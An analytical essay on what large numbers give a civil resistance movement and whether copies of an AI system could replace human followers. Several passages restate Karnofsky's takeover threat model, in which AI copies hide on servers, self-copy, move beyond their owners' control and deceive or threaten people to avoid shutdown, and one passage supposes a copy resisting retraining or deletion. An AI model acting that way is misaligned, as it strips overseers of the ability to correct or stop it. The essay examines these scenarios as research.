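# What mass participation gives a political challenger, and whether copies of one AI system could supply it

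## What do large numbers give a movement, and how does a copy of an AI differ from a follower?

Mass participation is the open involvement of a large and varied part of a population in a political campaign. A campaign is a connected series of actions towards one political goal, and can last days or years. The challenger is the person or group that tries to remove or coerce those in power, and the regime is the people and institutions that hold power. Most research on mass participation comes from the study of civil resistance, meaning strikes, boycotts, protests and other unarmed action outside the ordinary channels of voting and lobbying. In *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns*, Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan (2011) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns and found that the nonviolent ones succeeded nearly twice as often. They credited much of the difference to the nonviolent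 campaigns' larger number of participants.

All of those challengers had to recruit human followers. An AI system can run as many separate copies of itself as there is hardware for, and some writers on the risks of AI treat those copies as a population that could oppose a government, or all governments.

### Two views of numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell who also writes about AI, argued in 2022 that AI systems no smarter than people could defeat all of humanity if enough of them worked together. He set aside the question of whether they would have that goal. His estimate of their numbers relies on training a model taking far more computation than running it. In his example, training a human-level model takes about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computation used for training could therefore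 run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years. A developer that had just finished training could use the same amount of computation again to run some 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky noted that this population would equal 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population and be more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and find cheaper ways to run themselves, so their number would grow.

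The argument assumes that the copies coordinate, and that each can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. Even if both are true, people might still be able to switch the machines off. Karnofsky answered that the copies could conceal what they were doing on a company's servers, or could use payment, deception or threats to recruit human allies who would rent servers and hold property for them. The argument from numbers therefore relies partly on human help to protect the machines from shutdown, where they are most vulnerable.

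The other view comes from the study of movements. In *The AI and Democracy Movements Workshop*, an essay from about three months after a December 2024 meeting of activists and researchers, Chenoweth wrote that "people power is about people" and always will be. Chenoweth was discussing AI as a tool for movements, not replying to Karnofsky, and grouped it with the printing press, Gandhi's use of the international press, and the newspaper that helped Solidarity, the Polish opposition movement, grow to millions of members. In each case, the technology spread the message of a movement made up of people.

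The remark is also partly true by definition. Chenoweth defines people power movements as those in which large segments of society act together to demand political freedom and democracy, and 300 million copies on servers are not a segment of society in that sense. The copies might still get some of the same results in another way, but that depends on what the people in a movement do for it.

### Why rulers need other people

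Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, gave civil resistance research its usual account of power. Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, began from the observation that rulers have no power of their own. A president does not personally collect taxes, drive trains or guard prisons. Other people do, and the president's power consists in their continuing to do it. Sharp listed six sources from which a ruler draws:

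- authority, which is the subjects' acceptance of the ruler's right to command
- human resources, meaning how many people obey and assist, and how they organize
- the skills and knowledge of those people
- intangible factors such as habits of obedience or a shared ideology
- material resources, including money, transport and communications
- sanctions, which are the punishments a ruler can inflict

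Every one of these depends on cooperation. That includes sanctions, since police and soldiers are subjects too and can refuse an order.

Sharp concluded from this that a regime can lose power in stages. People first stop accepting its right to rule, and then some of them stop cooperating. The regime resorts to punishment, which works only if the police carry it out and the people punished fear it enough to resume obedience. If they keep refusing, Sharp thought, the regime is near its end. He added that the refusal has to be widespread and organized, because rulers can deal with isolated objectors one by one. He therefore stressed the importance of bodies that can act independently of the state, such as religious groups, villages, occupational groups and political parties, which he called "loci of power".

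Writers on civil resistance now more often speak of pillars of support, the groups whose cooperation a regime needs: soldiers, police, civil servants, business owners and state media. The term overlaps with "locus of power" but doesn't mean the same thing. A village church, for example, may be a locus of power because it can organize people against the ruler, but not a pillar because the ruler needs nothing from it. A loyalty shift occurs when members of a pillar stop obeying or change sides.

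In his 1980 essay collection, *Social Power and Political Freedom*, Sharp described a ruler's power as an intricate and fragile structure of relationships, but admitted that withdrawing support from it poses immense practical problems. In *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (1989), a sympathetic critique, Martin attributed some of those problems to the theory itself. Dividing people into rulers and subjects fits a dictatorship well enough, but in a typical bureaucracy nearly everyone has both superiors and subordinates. Workers who might strike differ in status, wages, gender and ethnicity, and the regime may have bought some of them with favors. Technology also matters, because a community that can feed and shelter itself can refuse cooperation for longer than one that relies on distant suppliers.

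Martin still thought Sharp's theory far better for activists than the structural theories he compared it with. Although neither man was writing about this, Martin's criticism implies that if consent operates through a particular arrangement of jobs and machines, changing that arrangement changes whose consent is needed. For example, a ministry that replaces its clerks with software no longer needs the clerks to agree.

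### Five benefits of numbers

Chenoweth and Stephan's account of the fall of Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines in 1986 shows most of what numbers can do for a challenger. Marcos declared himself the winner of an election, although monitors disputed his count. His opponent, Cory Aquino, led a rally of 2 million people. Filipinos then held a general strike, boycotted the state media and the businesses of Marcos's cronies, and started a run on state-controlled banks. A faction of the army broke away, and crowds of unarmed civilians, including nuns and priests, surrounded the rebels' barracks and stood between them and the troops still loyal to Marcos. Soon afterwards, US military helicopters took Marcos into exile.

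Large numbers give a movement legitimacy. A very large and mixed crowd is evidence that the public rejects the regime's claim to rule, and Sharp's sequence begins with this loss of authority. Numbers also make strikes and boycotts more effective, because a regime can tolerate the absence of a hundred workers more easily than that of a million. People from many walks of life bring different skills, which gives the movement more tactics to choose from and lets it move from rallies to boycotts when the police close the squares. Soldiers and officials are also more likely to shift their loyalty when a crowd is drawn from the whole society, because it includes some of their relatives, neighbors and fellow worshippers.

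The remaining benefit is survival under repression. A large movement can lose members to prison and carry on, and the repression may backfire, so that the regime loses more support than it gains in control. Sharp called this political jiu-jitsu. *Power in Nonviolence Theory*, in the Oxford International Encyclopedia of Peace, describes how brutal attacks on peaceful protesters can cause outrage, leading more people to join the protesters and withdraw support from the ruler. In November 1991, Indonesian troops killed more than two hundred nonviolent protesters in Dili, East Timor. A British cameraman filmed the massacre, and his footage was seen around the world. Chenoweth and Stephan treat the massacre as a major turning point for the independence campaign, which had seemed a lost cause when guerrillas fought it.

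Chenoweth and Stephan argue that nonviolent campaigns fail when they cannot recruit a robust, diverse and broadly based membership, so they do not credit these benefits to size alone. The need for diversity matters a good deal when the recruits are copies of one another.

### What a copy is

A copy is a separate running instance of a trained AI model. Training fixes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and every copy uses the same weights. The copies differ in their context, which is the instructions, documents, messages and earlier results that each copy has to work from. One copy may be checking a hospital's accounts while another writes software, and neither has access to the other's work unless a person or a program passes it along.

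A movement has to persuade human followers to join. Chenoweth and Stephan describe moral, physical, informational and commitment barriers to joining a campaign. Roughly, people must think the cause and its methods are right, be physically able to take part, know what is going on, and accept the sacrifices involved. A copy of an AI doesn't face these barriers in that form. A person or another AI starts it on a computer, which takes computing power instead of persuasion. Copies also lack the divisions of wage and ethnicity that Martin saw among workers. They are likely to agree with each other, but not certain to, because the same weights can produce different answers in different contexts.

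A copy of an AI lacks nearly everything that connects a follower to the rest of society. It has no body to put in front of a tank, no citizenship, no family, and no job in its own name to resign from. Comparing headcounts also hides what the regime loses when a person joins a movement. A tax clerk who joins and stops working adds a member to the movement and leaves the regime short a clerk, whereas an AI that starts another copy of itself on a rented server gives the challenger one more worker without taking anything from the regime.

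The possible number of copies is rising fast. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, Jason Li estimated that the hardware capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. AI agents are models that carry out tasks over many steps. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many agents could run at once, using projected shipments from 2025 through 2027 of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits production of AI chips. They calculated how many chips the memory would allow and multiplied by the number of agents one chip can run at once, counting each continuously running session of a model as one agent.

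Running day and night on today's most capable models, these agents would work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, Li and Bye's estimate rises to about 1.9 billion employees. A 168-hour week contains 4.2 working weeks of 40 hours, so the first estimate corresponds to about 33 million to 167 million sessions running at any moment.

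Karnofsky imagined his 300 million copies for around 2036. The hardware for a population on that scale may exist much sooner, although delays in building data centers could hold it back. But his figure was for one developer running one model, while Li and Bye's covers the whole projected supply of chips. Competing companies will divide those chips among many models and also use them for purposes other than running agents. To run its own copies on all of them, an AI would first have to get the chips from those companies.

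### Four places a benefit can come from

Whether copies can replace followers depends on why the followers were useful. Large numbers can help a movement because of how much work participants do, how they differ from one another, their recognition as persons, or the positions they hold. We can test this by imagining copies in the participants' place and asking which benefits would remain.

Before the Philippine election, a citizens' organization trained half a million volunteers to monitor the vote. Copies of an AI could do some of that work well, such as collecting and comparing tallies. But a monitor was also a citizen who had stood in the polling station and whose neighbors could ask what happened there. The run on the banks depended on people's positions, since only those with deposits could take part. The nuns and priests at the barracks did very little work in the ordinary sense, but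 they mattered because the soldiers facing them saw people they would be ashamed to shoot.

More copies do more work, but they add less variety because identical weights tend to produce similar ideas and similar mistakes. The degree to which participants think, act or fail alike is called correlation, and when it is high, each new participant contributes less than the one before. An AI cannot gain recognition by running more instances, because recognition depends on how other people regard them. Position depends on where a copy works. Ten thousand copies on a rented server may hold no position, but a ministry would notice losing the single copy that runs its payroll, so that copy does hold one.

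### Unauthorized and deployed AI

A copy's position depends on where it is placed, so the same model can be a very different challenger in different circumstances. Karnofsky described two scenarios. In one, people have been cautious and are running few AI systems. A single AI breaks into enough servers to make some copies of itself, finds a few human allies, earns money and rents more machines. When an AI starts copies of itself without a person doing it, this is called self-copying, and researchers have begun to test how well models can do it. These unauthorized copies may do a lot of work, but nobody relies on them, and anyone who finds them on a server has good reason to delete them.

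In the other case, people themselves create enormous numbers of copies because it is profitable. The AI is already deployed throughout the economy, where it takes part in company decisions and operates vehicles, robots or military drones. Its copies fill roles once held by human members of a pillar of support, and people who shut them down harm their own interests.

AI companies are already partly in this second situation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, reports that AI systems increasingly help to build their own successors. The company proposed to track how much of its research and development AI performs and how well people can oversee and interrupt AI agents. The first measure bears on how much the company would lose without its AI, and the second on whether the company could still stop the AI.

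Karnofsky suggested that deployed copies of an AI might use their access to set up servers outside their owners' control. Moving to hidden servers would make the copies harder to switch off, but by leaving their jobs they would also give up the position that made them hard to do without.

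## Does the size of a movement itself make it win?

Most of the statistical evidence that numbers help a challenger comes from Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes (NAVCO), a dataset that Chenoweth and Stephan built to test whether civil resistance could work better than armed revolt. Chenoweth read this claim in the materials for a 2006 workshop and suspected that the famous successes were outliers. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy*, Stephan, another participant, challenged Chenoweth to design a study of the question. The dataset they assembled covers 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006. *Why Civil Resistance Works*, their 2008 article, reported that major nonviolent campaigns had succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent.

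### What counts as a campaign and a success

Nearly all the campaigns in NAVCO aimed to overthrow a regime, end a foreign occupation or secede from a state. The dataset leaves out reform movements, such as the American civil rights movement. To find nonviolent campaigns, Stephan and Chenoweth started with the scholarly literature, checked their findings against encyclopedias and case studies, and asked experts which major conflicts they had missed. For violent campaigns, they relied mainly on a database that includes only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Campaigns often mix methods, so the researchers sorted them by their main method and classed a campaign as violent if it committed a significant amount of violence.

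Each campaign appears once, in the year it peaked. That is normally the year when the most people took part, or the year the campaign ended if membership wasn't recorded. A campaign counted as a success if it got what it asked for within two years of ending and its own actions had a discernible effect on that outcome. The article grew into a 2011 book, which opens with *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns* and allows only one year from the peak. Under these rules, the Greek resistance to the Nazi occupation isn't a full success, because the German withdrawal can't be credited to the resistance alone. India's independence movement is only a partial success, because the British took more than a year to leave.

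Success rates also varied by goal. Nonviolent campaigns had a large advantage when they tried to remove a regime and a slight one in most conflicts over territory. The exception was secession, where no nonviolent campaign succeeded and only four of the 41 violent ones did.

### The participation advantage

Chenoweth and Stephan's explanation is that unarmed campaigns draw more people because they are easier to join than armed ones. Chenoweth told Messman, of the newspaper *Street Spirit*, that the average nonviolent campaign was about four times as large as the average violent one. In a 2016 Diplomatic Courier article, using data up to 2015, Chenoweth put the ratio at about 11 to 1. Headcounts of past uprisings are evidently rough, but nonviolent campaigns are larger on average by both figures.

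The statistical models in the book fit this account fairly well. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reran all eight of the main ones, which estimate how much each factor multiplies the odds of success when the others stay fixed. In the fullest model, being nonviolent multiplies a campaign's odds of success by about 3.8 if the number of participants is left out, but only by about 1.5 if it is included, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Size remains strongly associated with success when the other factors are held fixed. Assuming the model uses natural logarithms, as such models usually do, doubling the number of participants raises the odds of success by about 43 percent, while doubling a country's population lowers them by about 26 percent. The model therefore links success roughly to the share of the country that takes part.

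Nonviolence may work largely by attracting people. But Dworschak pointed out that a movement's size could also determine its method, because a movement that already has many supporters can do without weapons. Only 134 of the 323 campaigns had complete enough records for the fullest models. Among those, 29 of 50 nonviolent campaigns and 23 of 84 violent ones succeeded.

### The 3.5 percent rule

Chenoweth's best-known claim about size and success came in a 2013 talk, after the book was published, and was that no government in the data had withstood a campaign involving 3.5 percent of its population at the campaign's peak. In an interview for Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social political change* (2019), Chenoweth said that this proportion "guarantees" success. In the United States, it came to about 11.5 million people, roughly three times the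 turnout of the 2017 Women's March. Chenoweth was imagining those people refusing to cooperate for nine to 18 months.

Activists adopted the 3.5 percent figure as a target, and Chenoweth has since qualified it heavily. In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2024), Chenoweth called it a descriptive statistic about a sample of past movements. Most of the mass nonviolent movements that won never reached 3.5 percent, and at least one, in Bahrain, failed with more than 6 percent. Harvard Magazine adds Brunei as a second exception. Chenoweth still finds that movements with higher peak participation tend to do better, but thinks that organization, momentum, strategic leadership and staying power probably matter about as much. Chenoweth also notes that these often come before high turnout.

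That last point weakens the rule more than the exceptions do. If movements used to reach 3.5 percent only after years of organizing, their size partly reflected that organizing. A campaign that aims directly for 3.5 percent may get there without building the same organization.

### Does size cause success?

One reason for doubt is that some campaigns were never recorded. Stephan and Chenoweth conceded in 2008 that their data probably leaned towards success, because nonviolent campaigns "crushed in their infancy" cannot appear in it. Dworschak compared this to a drunk man looking for his keys under the streetlight because the light is better there. A failed armed revolt leaves a record in its death toll, but a peaceful one that the police break up in a week may leave almost no record. Some of the sources for the list of nonviolent campaigns made this worse. One was a study of countries that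 had moved from autocracy to democracy, so most of its campaigns had succeeded. Another was a bibliography that emphasised British examples and included only English-language works held by British libraries.

Dworschak tested how many failures it would take to change the result by adding hypothetical failed nonviolent campaigns to the most detailed model in which nonviolence still had a statistically significant effect. In most simulations, the effect was no longer significant after one was added. When Dworschak left size out of the model, the advantage of nonviolence typically survived up to 17 added failures, or seven in a stricter version. The political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq had already argued that NAVCO omitted 13 campaigns in South America alone, 11 of them nonviolent, and that only three of those 11 had succeeded. Chenoweth accepted that some cases were missing but noted that Lehoucq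 may have used different rules for including them. Chenoweth and Stephan had also run a check in which they treated half of the violent campaigns as failed nonviolent ones. Violence still wasn't more successful, although the comparison didn't adjust for other differences between the campaigns.

These tests concern nonviolence, and the failed movements missing from the data create a different problem for studying size. A movement that the police crush in its first week ends up small because it failed. If researchers could find and add all such movements, the correlation between size and success would probably get stronger, but it would be no better as evidence that size causes success.

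A movement can also grow because it is already succeeding. People who would never join a hopeless protest may join one that seems likely to win, since the danger has dropped and being on the winning side has some value. Because NAVCO records each campaign in its peak year, it can't show whether growth or success came first, and Stephan and Chenoweth warned that this limited them to tentative causal claims. In the Philippines, Aquino's rally came before the army split, but the crowds gathered around the barracks after it, partly because the split was the best sign yet that Marcos could fall.

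Some conditions could make a movement both large and successful. When a regime is weak, with its officials quarrelling and its treasury empty, protest is safer and victory is more likely, whatever the turnout. The book's models control for how democratic the country was, its material capabilities and whether it used violence against the campaign. They don't include whether the elite had begun to split, or how well organized the campaign was before it grew. Organization may be the more important omission. Chenoweth's mentor James Lawson, who led the lunch-counter sit-ins in Nashville, spent months listening to people in their homes before planning an action. The boycotts he later organized drew very large numbers, but a headcount at their peak would not have measured the months of visits.

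More recently, Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, reported that the book had misreported some results in its own favor and that others did not survive reasonable changes to the models. They concluded that the data do not support a strong, unconditional advantage for nonviolence, but added that this is not evidence that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth, in *Data Projects*, lists an August 2026 working paper with Stephan whose title, *Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong*, suggests a reply. This dispute is about whether nonviolent methods work better than violent ones. The association between a movement's size and its success has held up better. It stayed significant in Dworschak's rerun, where the effect of nonviolence did not, though an association alone does not show that size causes success.

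### Crowds that throw stones

Alexei Anisin criticized the dataset on different grounds in *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020). He objected to dividing campaigns into violent and nonviolent, since many movements use what he calls unarmed violence, such as rioting or throwing stones without taking up firearms. Others turn violent only in response to an attack. He also added campaigns from the nineteenth century and some from the twentieth that NAVCO had missed, and found that 48 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded.

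That is only five points below the original 53 percent, so the objection about missing cases is less serious than the one about categories. If some of the successful campaigns counted as nonviolent also involved burning police cars, their victories are poor evidence that nonviolent discipline works. Monika Onken, Dalilah Shemia-Goeke and Brian Martin (the same Martin who criticized Sharp's theory of power) replied in *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance* that Anisin had raised valuable points, but they did not accept the whole critique. Anisin answered in *Reinforcing Criticisms of Civil Resistance* (2021), which defends unarmed violence as a separate category and describes how it can help a campaign succeed.

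Neither side's position settles much about size. A crowd of 200,000 is large even if some of its members throw stones, and many of the benefits that Chenoweth and Stephan attribute to participation could remain despite some disorder. The exchange does show how much the results depend on researchers' judgments in classifying the cases.

### Rain on Tax Day

Researchers can't assign revolutions to countries at random, but the weather can vary turnout at a one-day protest almost at random. *Do Political Protests Matter?*, by Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, uses rain to study the rallies that the Tea Party, then a new conservative movement, held across the United States on April 15, 2009, the day income taxes were due. Rain keeps people at home for reasons that have little to do with their opinions. If otherwise similar places later differed in their politics depending on whether it had rained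 that day, rally attendance is a likely cause.

Places with good weather had bigger Tea Party rallies and then a stronger local movement. In an early draft, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2011) measured that strength by donations, media coverage, social network activity and other measures. Good weather on the day of the rallies also led to more public support for Tea Party positions and more Republican votes in the 2010 midterm elections. Members of Congress whose districts had large protests voted more conservatively. Madestam and colleagues estimated that each additional protester produced well over one more Republican vote. The abstract of a draft, which The American Prospect reprinted, put the number at seven to fourteen.

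This is much better evidence of causation than a comparison of whole campaigns, because where it rained did not depend on where the Tea Party was already winning. But rain can spoil a rally without keeping people away, for example by cutting the speeches short. The movement was also trying to win elections in a democracy, where changes in opinion become power through votes. A dictator who doesn't count votes honestly can ignore that pressure, at least for a while.

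Madestam and colleagues also concluded that the protests influenced political views and did not only reveal views that people already held. The rally left behind a local movement that kept raising money and attracting attention for the next year and a half.

### Momentum

If a crowd matters because of what it goes on to do, its size on one day is an incomplete measure. Chenoweth and Belgioioso, in *The Physics of Dissent and the Effects of Movement Momentum*, borrowed a formula from mechanics, where momentum is mass times velocity. Their mass is the number of participants and their velocity is the number of protest events in a week:

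momentum = participants × events per week

By this measure, 20,000 people who protest five times in a week have the same momentum as 100,000 who protest once. Chenoweth and Belgioioso found that in African countries between 1990 and 2014, higher momentum was associated with more irregular exits, in which leaders left office outside the normal rules. They suggested that a movement with fairly modest support might compensate by holding its protests close together, which increases the disruption.

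In their own account of *The Physics of Dissent*, Chenoweth and Belgioioso pointed to the 2019 revolutions in Algeria and Sudan, each with about 1 million active protesters. Both countries had more than 40 million people, so turnout was below 2.5 percent, well short of the supposed threshold. But the study's measure has the same weakness as a headcount, since people may protest more often when they can see a leader is about to fall, and Chenoweth and Belgioioso did not claim to have shown cause and effect. Their findings still make it less likely that numbers alone explain success. If timing can partly replace size, some of what a large crowd achieves comes from disruption, and a smaller group might be able to cause it too.

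### Falling success rates

The success rate of nonviolent campaigns, which made mass participation look so effective, has also fallen. It was 65 percent in the 1990s and has been less than 34 percent since 2010, according to Harvard Magazine's article of July 2025. In a keynote speech that April in *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements*, Chenoweth (2025) said that the rate had fallen especially fast over the previous ten years and that nonviolent campaigns' advantage over armed ones was shrinking. Armed campaigns have also become less successful, and Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy* gives their success rate since 2010 as 8 percent, from Chenoweth's earlier figures. By that count nonviolent campaigns were still about four times as likely to succeed, a larger ratio than in the original data, so how far their advantage has shrunk depends on the measure.

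The decline in the success of nonviolent campaigns seems to support the importance of size. Holmberg's *The decline in success of nonviolent conflicts* (2023) cites Chenoweth's figures for average peak participation, which was 2 percent of the population in the 1980s, 2.7 percent in the 1990s and 1.3 percent since 2010. Participation and success were both highest in the 1990s and then fell. Holmberg also used a later version of NAVCO to compare campaigns from 1945 to 1999 with campaigns from 2000 to 2013. The later campaigns were worse at mobilizing people and at using leverage, which means exploiting what a regime depends on.

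Crowds have shrunk, but regimes have also changed. Chenoweth attributes much of the decline in peaceful campaigns' success to regimes learning to control information, divide movements and keep their own officials loyal. Armed campaigns have been failing more often too, so some of the cause must lie outside what peaceful protesters do.

Movements can also now use social media to bring thousands of people into the streets at short notice, and Chenoweth thinks that demonstrations convey less urgency as a result. Holmberg, summarizing Chenoweth's earlier work, writes that movements formed this way are less able to plan, negotiate and keep up the pressure, and that they rely on street protest instead of strikes and other disruptive methods that take more preparation. Crowds seem to count for less now that they are easier to assemble, as one would expect if a large crowd used to be a sign of years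 of organizing. But regimes also adapted, so it is hard to say how much of the decline this explains.

### Counting copies

An AI system that can start copies of itself can assemble numbers even more easily than a movement with a social media account. If someone entered 12 million copies into the NAVCO model in place of 12 million Americans, it would return a high chance of success. That result would be meaningless because the participants in the data were people, and the model cannot separate the effect of their number from the effect of everything else they brought, such as jobs, relatives and reputations.

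The momentum formula gives even stranger results. A thousand copies that each signed a new online petition every minute would take part in 10,080 events a week, for a momentum of about 10 million. A million people who marched every day would have a momentum of only 7 million, yet no government would find the petitions more alarming. A march takes people away from work, blocks streets and forces the police to decide what to do. The formula measures disruption only because human protests usually do such things.

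The rainfall study has the same limitation. The people who attended on dry days lived among the voters whose views later changed, and could vote themselves. Copies might help run a local movement after a rally, for example by keeping membership lists and writing fundraising appeals. If large movements have won mainly because they were well organized, that work could help a challenger a lot, and it might not take many copies. But any number of extra copies would add nothing if movements won because the crowd included the regime's own clerks and relatives of its soldiers.

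## Why does a crowd confer legitimacy, and could copies of an AI do the same?

In Sharp's account, a regime's fall begins with a loss of legitimacy. A hostile crowd can speed that loss by providing information about how many people object and how much they will risk to say so. A crowd also has standing, because the regime needs its members' consent to claim that it rules rightfully. Opinion polls can provide some of the same information without a crowd, and an elected parliament has standing without one. An AI with many copies might therefore provide either information or standing without the other.

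### Hidden discontent

People under a repressive government have good reason to lie about what they think of it. The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, called this preference falsification and used it to explain why some revolutions surprise nearly everyone. In September 1977, 16 months before the shah of Iran went into exile, a CIA study found his position very secure. The following May, his wife asked who Khomeini was. Khomeini, who led the revolution from abroad, told close associates that spring that the shah would survive. Kuran argued that people who privately hated the regime had kept supporting it in public, so even its enemies couldn't see how numerous they were.

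In Kuran's model, a person's private preference is the position they would take in a secret ballot, and their public preference is the one they express. When people choose which side to support in public, they weigh two things:

value of a public position = reputation + integrity

Reputation covers the rewards and punishments for publicly supporting one side, and it improves as that side appears to grow. Integrity is the satisfaction of saying what one believes. While the opposition looks weak, most of its sympathizers keep quiet. If it seems to grow, reputation and integrity together come to favor supporting it for one person after another, and the shah's most devoted supporters change sides last, if they change at all. Kuran left out the hope of affecting the outcome because one person's influence on it is negligible.

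A simplified example shows how little it may take to start this process. Imagine ten people, each of whom will protest once a certain number of others are protesting. The first needs no others, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to nine. The first person goes out, the second follows, and soon all ten are protesting. Now suppose the second person needs two others instead of one. The first person then protests alone. The discontent is almost the same in both cases, but an observer would see an uprising in the first and one eccentric in the second.

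### Thirteen Mondays in Leipzig

Since the early 1980s, a small congregation had met on Mondays at St. Nicholas Church in Leipzig, East Germany, to pray for peace. On September 4, 1989, about 1,200 people gathered there with banners calling for an open country, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*. In *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997), the political scientist Susanne Lohmann counted demonstrations on thirteen consecutive Mondays from September 25. Turnout peaked on November 6 at more than 300,000. The Berlin Wall fell a few days later, and East Germany ceased to exist within a year.

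East Germans had not held mass demonstrations since June 1953, when 500,000 people joined a revolt and the authorities crushed it. Anyone who marched in September 1989 had reason to be afraid. Marching was therefore a costly signal, an act that shows conviction because people without it would not take the risk.

Lohmann's earlier study of Leipzig, *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), covers 42 Monday demonstrations between 1989 and 1991. It interprets them as a cascade, in which the protests made public some of what people had privately known or suspected about the regime. Once that information was out, the regime was no longer viable. The demonstrations then slowly died away. Lohmann attributed this to their having less left to reveal, but people also had less to protest about once the old government was gone.

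The 1997 article reviews a book by three sociologists and pollsters who had asked 1,300 Leipzig residents why they took part in the protests. Many said they had believed their own participation made a difference. Lohmann objected that survey respondents aren't rewarded for honesty or penalized for error, and that by late 1990 everyone knew the protests had worked. What people did when protesting was dangerous is better evidence of what they wanted than their survey answers.

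Lohmann used a small model to show what turnout can reveal. Ten people would each gain one unit from a change of regime, and any three of them can bring it about by revolting. Each knows their own cost of taking part, which lies between zero and one. In one equilibrium, meaning a pattern that nobody has reason to depart from, people join if their cost is below about 0.28, which is also the chance that their own participation will be decisive. Turning out therefore shows that a person's cost is less than about 28 percent of what they stand to gain. In another equilibrium, the same ten people all stay at home, so the absence of a protest is poor evidence that people are content.

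Kuran and Lohmann disagree about motives. Lohmann's protesters care about their chance of tipping the result, but in a crowd of 300,000 that chance is tiny, and Lohmann granted that very large turnouts are a challenge for such models. Kuran's account does not have this problem. On either view, a person's attendance reveals something because they could have stayed at home and had a reason to. In Lohmann's theory, a protest's effect also depends on whether more people come than others expected, and a crowd of moderates hurts a regime more than a crowd of extremists, because observers discount people who would protest in any case.

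An AI that starts 300,000 copies of itself on rented servers has made one decision. The copies show that it can afford the hardware, but none of them has overcome a fear of arrest or was recently a moderate. A deployed copy might have something to lose by refusing if its developer would respond by retraining or deleting it, and if it preferred to avoid that. Its refusal could then be evidence of how strongly it objects. But the next copy has the same weights, so its refusal would add little to what people had learned from the first.

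### The effective number of voices

Statisticians have a formula for how much is lost when voices repeat each other. Suppose that n people judge the same question, that their errors are typically the same size, and that the correlation between any two people's errors is r. If the errors were independent, averaging the judgments would divide the variance, a measure of the spread of error, by n. With correlation, the variance of the average is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of a single judgment. The group is therefore worth this many independent voices:

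effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula gives an effective number of about 99 for 10,000 people with a correlation of 0.01, but only about 2 for 10,000 copies with a correlation of 0.5. Both correlations are illustrative, not measured. For any positive correlation r, the effective number approaches 1/r as n grows and never exceeds it. At 0.5, ten copies count as 1.8 voices, and Karnofsky's 300 million would count as only about 2.

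The formula also discounts human crowds. At a correlation of 0.01, a hundred people count as about 50 voices, and adding another 9,900 only brings the total to 99. The correlation will be higher if everyone comes from one congregation whose priest asked them to attend. The diversity that Chenoweth and Stephan stressed matters partly because a crowd from many parts of society has fewer shared reasons to be wrong.

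A model doesn't have a single value of r, because correlation depends on the question and on what each copy has seen. If 10,000 copies each read the records of a different prison, they could report 10,000 different sets of facts, with some shared blind spots. Those reports might do real damage to a regime by exposing what it was like, as the Leipzig crowds also did. But people would believe the reports because they could check the files, however many copies had read them. On a question such as whether the government should resign, the copies have much less separate evidence to draw on.

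Someone could lower the correlation on that question too, by using many different models or giving each copy a long history of its own. If the correlation among 10,000 AI systems fell to 0.01, the formula would give the same result for them as for the 10,000 people. A government might then benefit from consulting them, but it could still say that it governs people and doesn't need the systems' consent.

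### Whose consent counts

Citizens have standing whether or not they are independent of one another. Identical twins who agree about everything still get two votes, and if all of a union's members support the same party, each member's vote still counts. By contrast, 10,000 randomly chosen foreigners might give a country excellent and largely independent advice about its taxes, but if its government ignored them, no one would conclude that it had lost the consent of the governed.

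Democratic theorists usually argue that either those whose interests a decision affects or those who are subject to it should have a say. Read loosely, the affected-interests test includes almost anything with a goal, even a virus that a vaccine program wipes out. To avoid that result, some theorists also require certain capacities, such as the ability to feel or to make political judgments. Existing AI systems are at best doubtful candidates, and running more copies of one would not help it pass any of these tests.

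In *Social Movements*, the sociologist Charles Tilly named four things that participants display to make their movement's standing visible: worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. They show worthiness by dressing neatly, behaving soberly and including clergy or mothers with children. They show unity by singing together or wearing the same badge, and numbers by filling streets or signing petitions. They show commitment when they come out in bad weather, when old and disabled people take part, or when they hold firm under repression. Tilly counted the public as part of a campaign, along with the claimants and the authorities, so a display succeeds only if onlookers can recognize it.

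Copies can easily produce unity and numbers, but their unity can make their numbers less convincing. A priest and a steelworker who chant the same slogan have each probably put aside some disagreement to do it, whereas copies have put aside nothing. The more perfectly the copies agree, the more the audience will suspect that it is hearing from one participant. Worthiness and commitment are even harder for copies to show. A copy can write politely, but the clergy in Tilly's example matter because their neighbors already respect them. A copy also can't show commitment by standing in the rain, and it sacrifices little by offering to be deleted if another can take its place a minute later.

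### Votes for minds that can be copied

People might come to see some AI systems as having standing, and there is a serious argument that they should. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) start from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that a full member of society is anyone with a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue a view of what is good. They argue that neither capacity requires sentience, so an AI that felt nothing could be a person with valid claims of its own. They do not think current systems qualify, or that future ones will by accident, but they believe developers may soon be able to build one that does.

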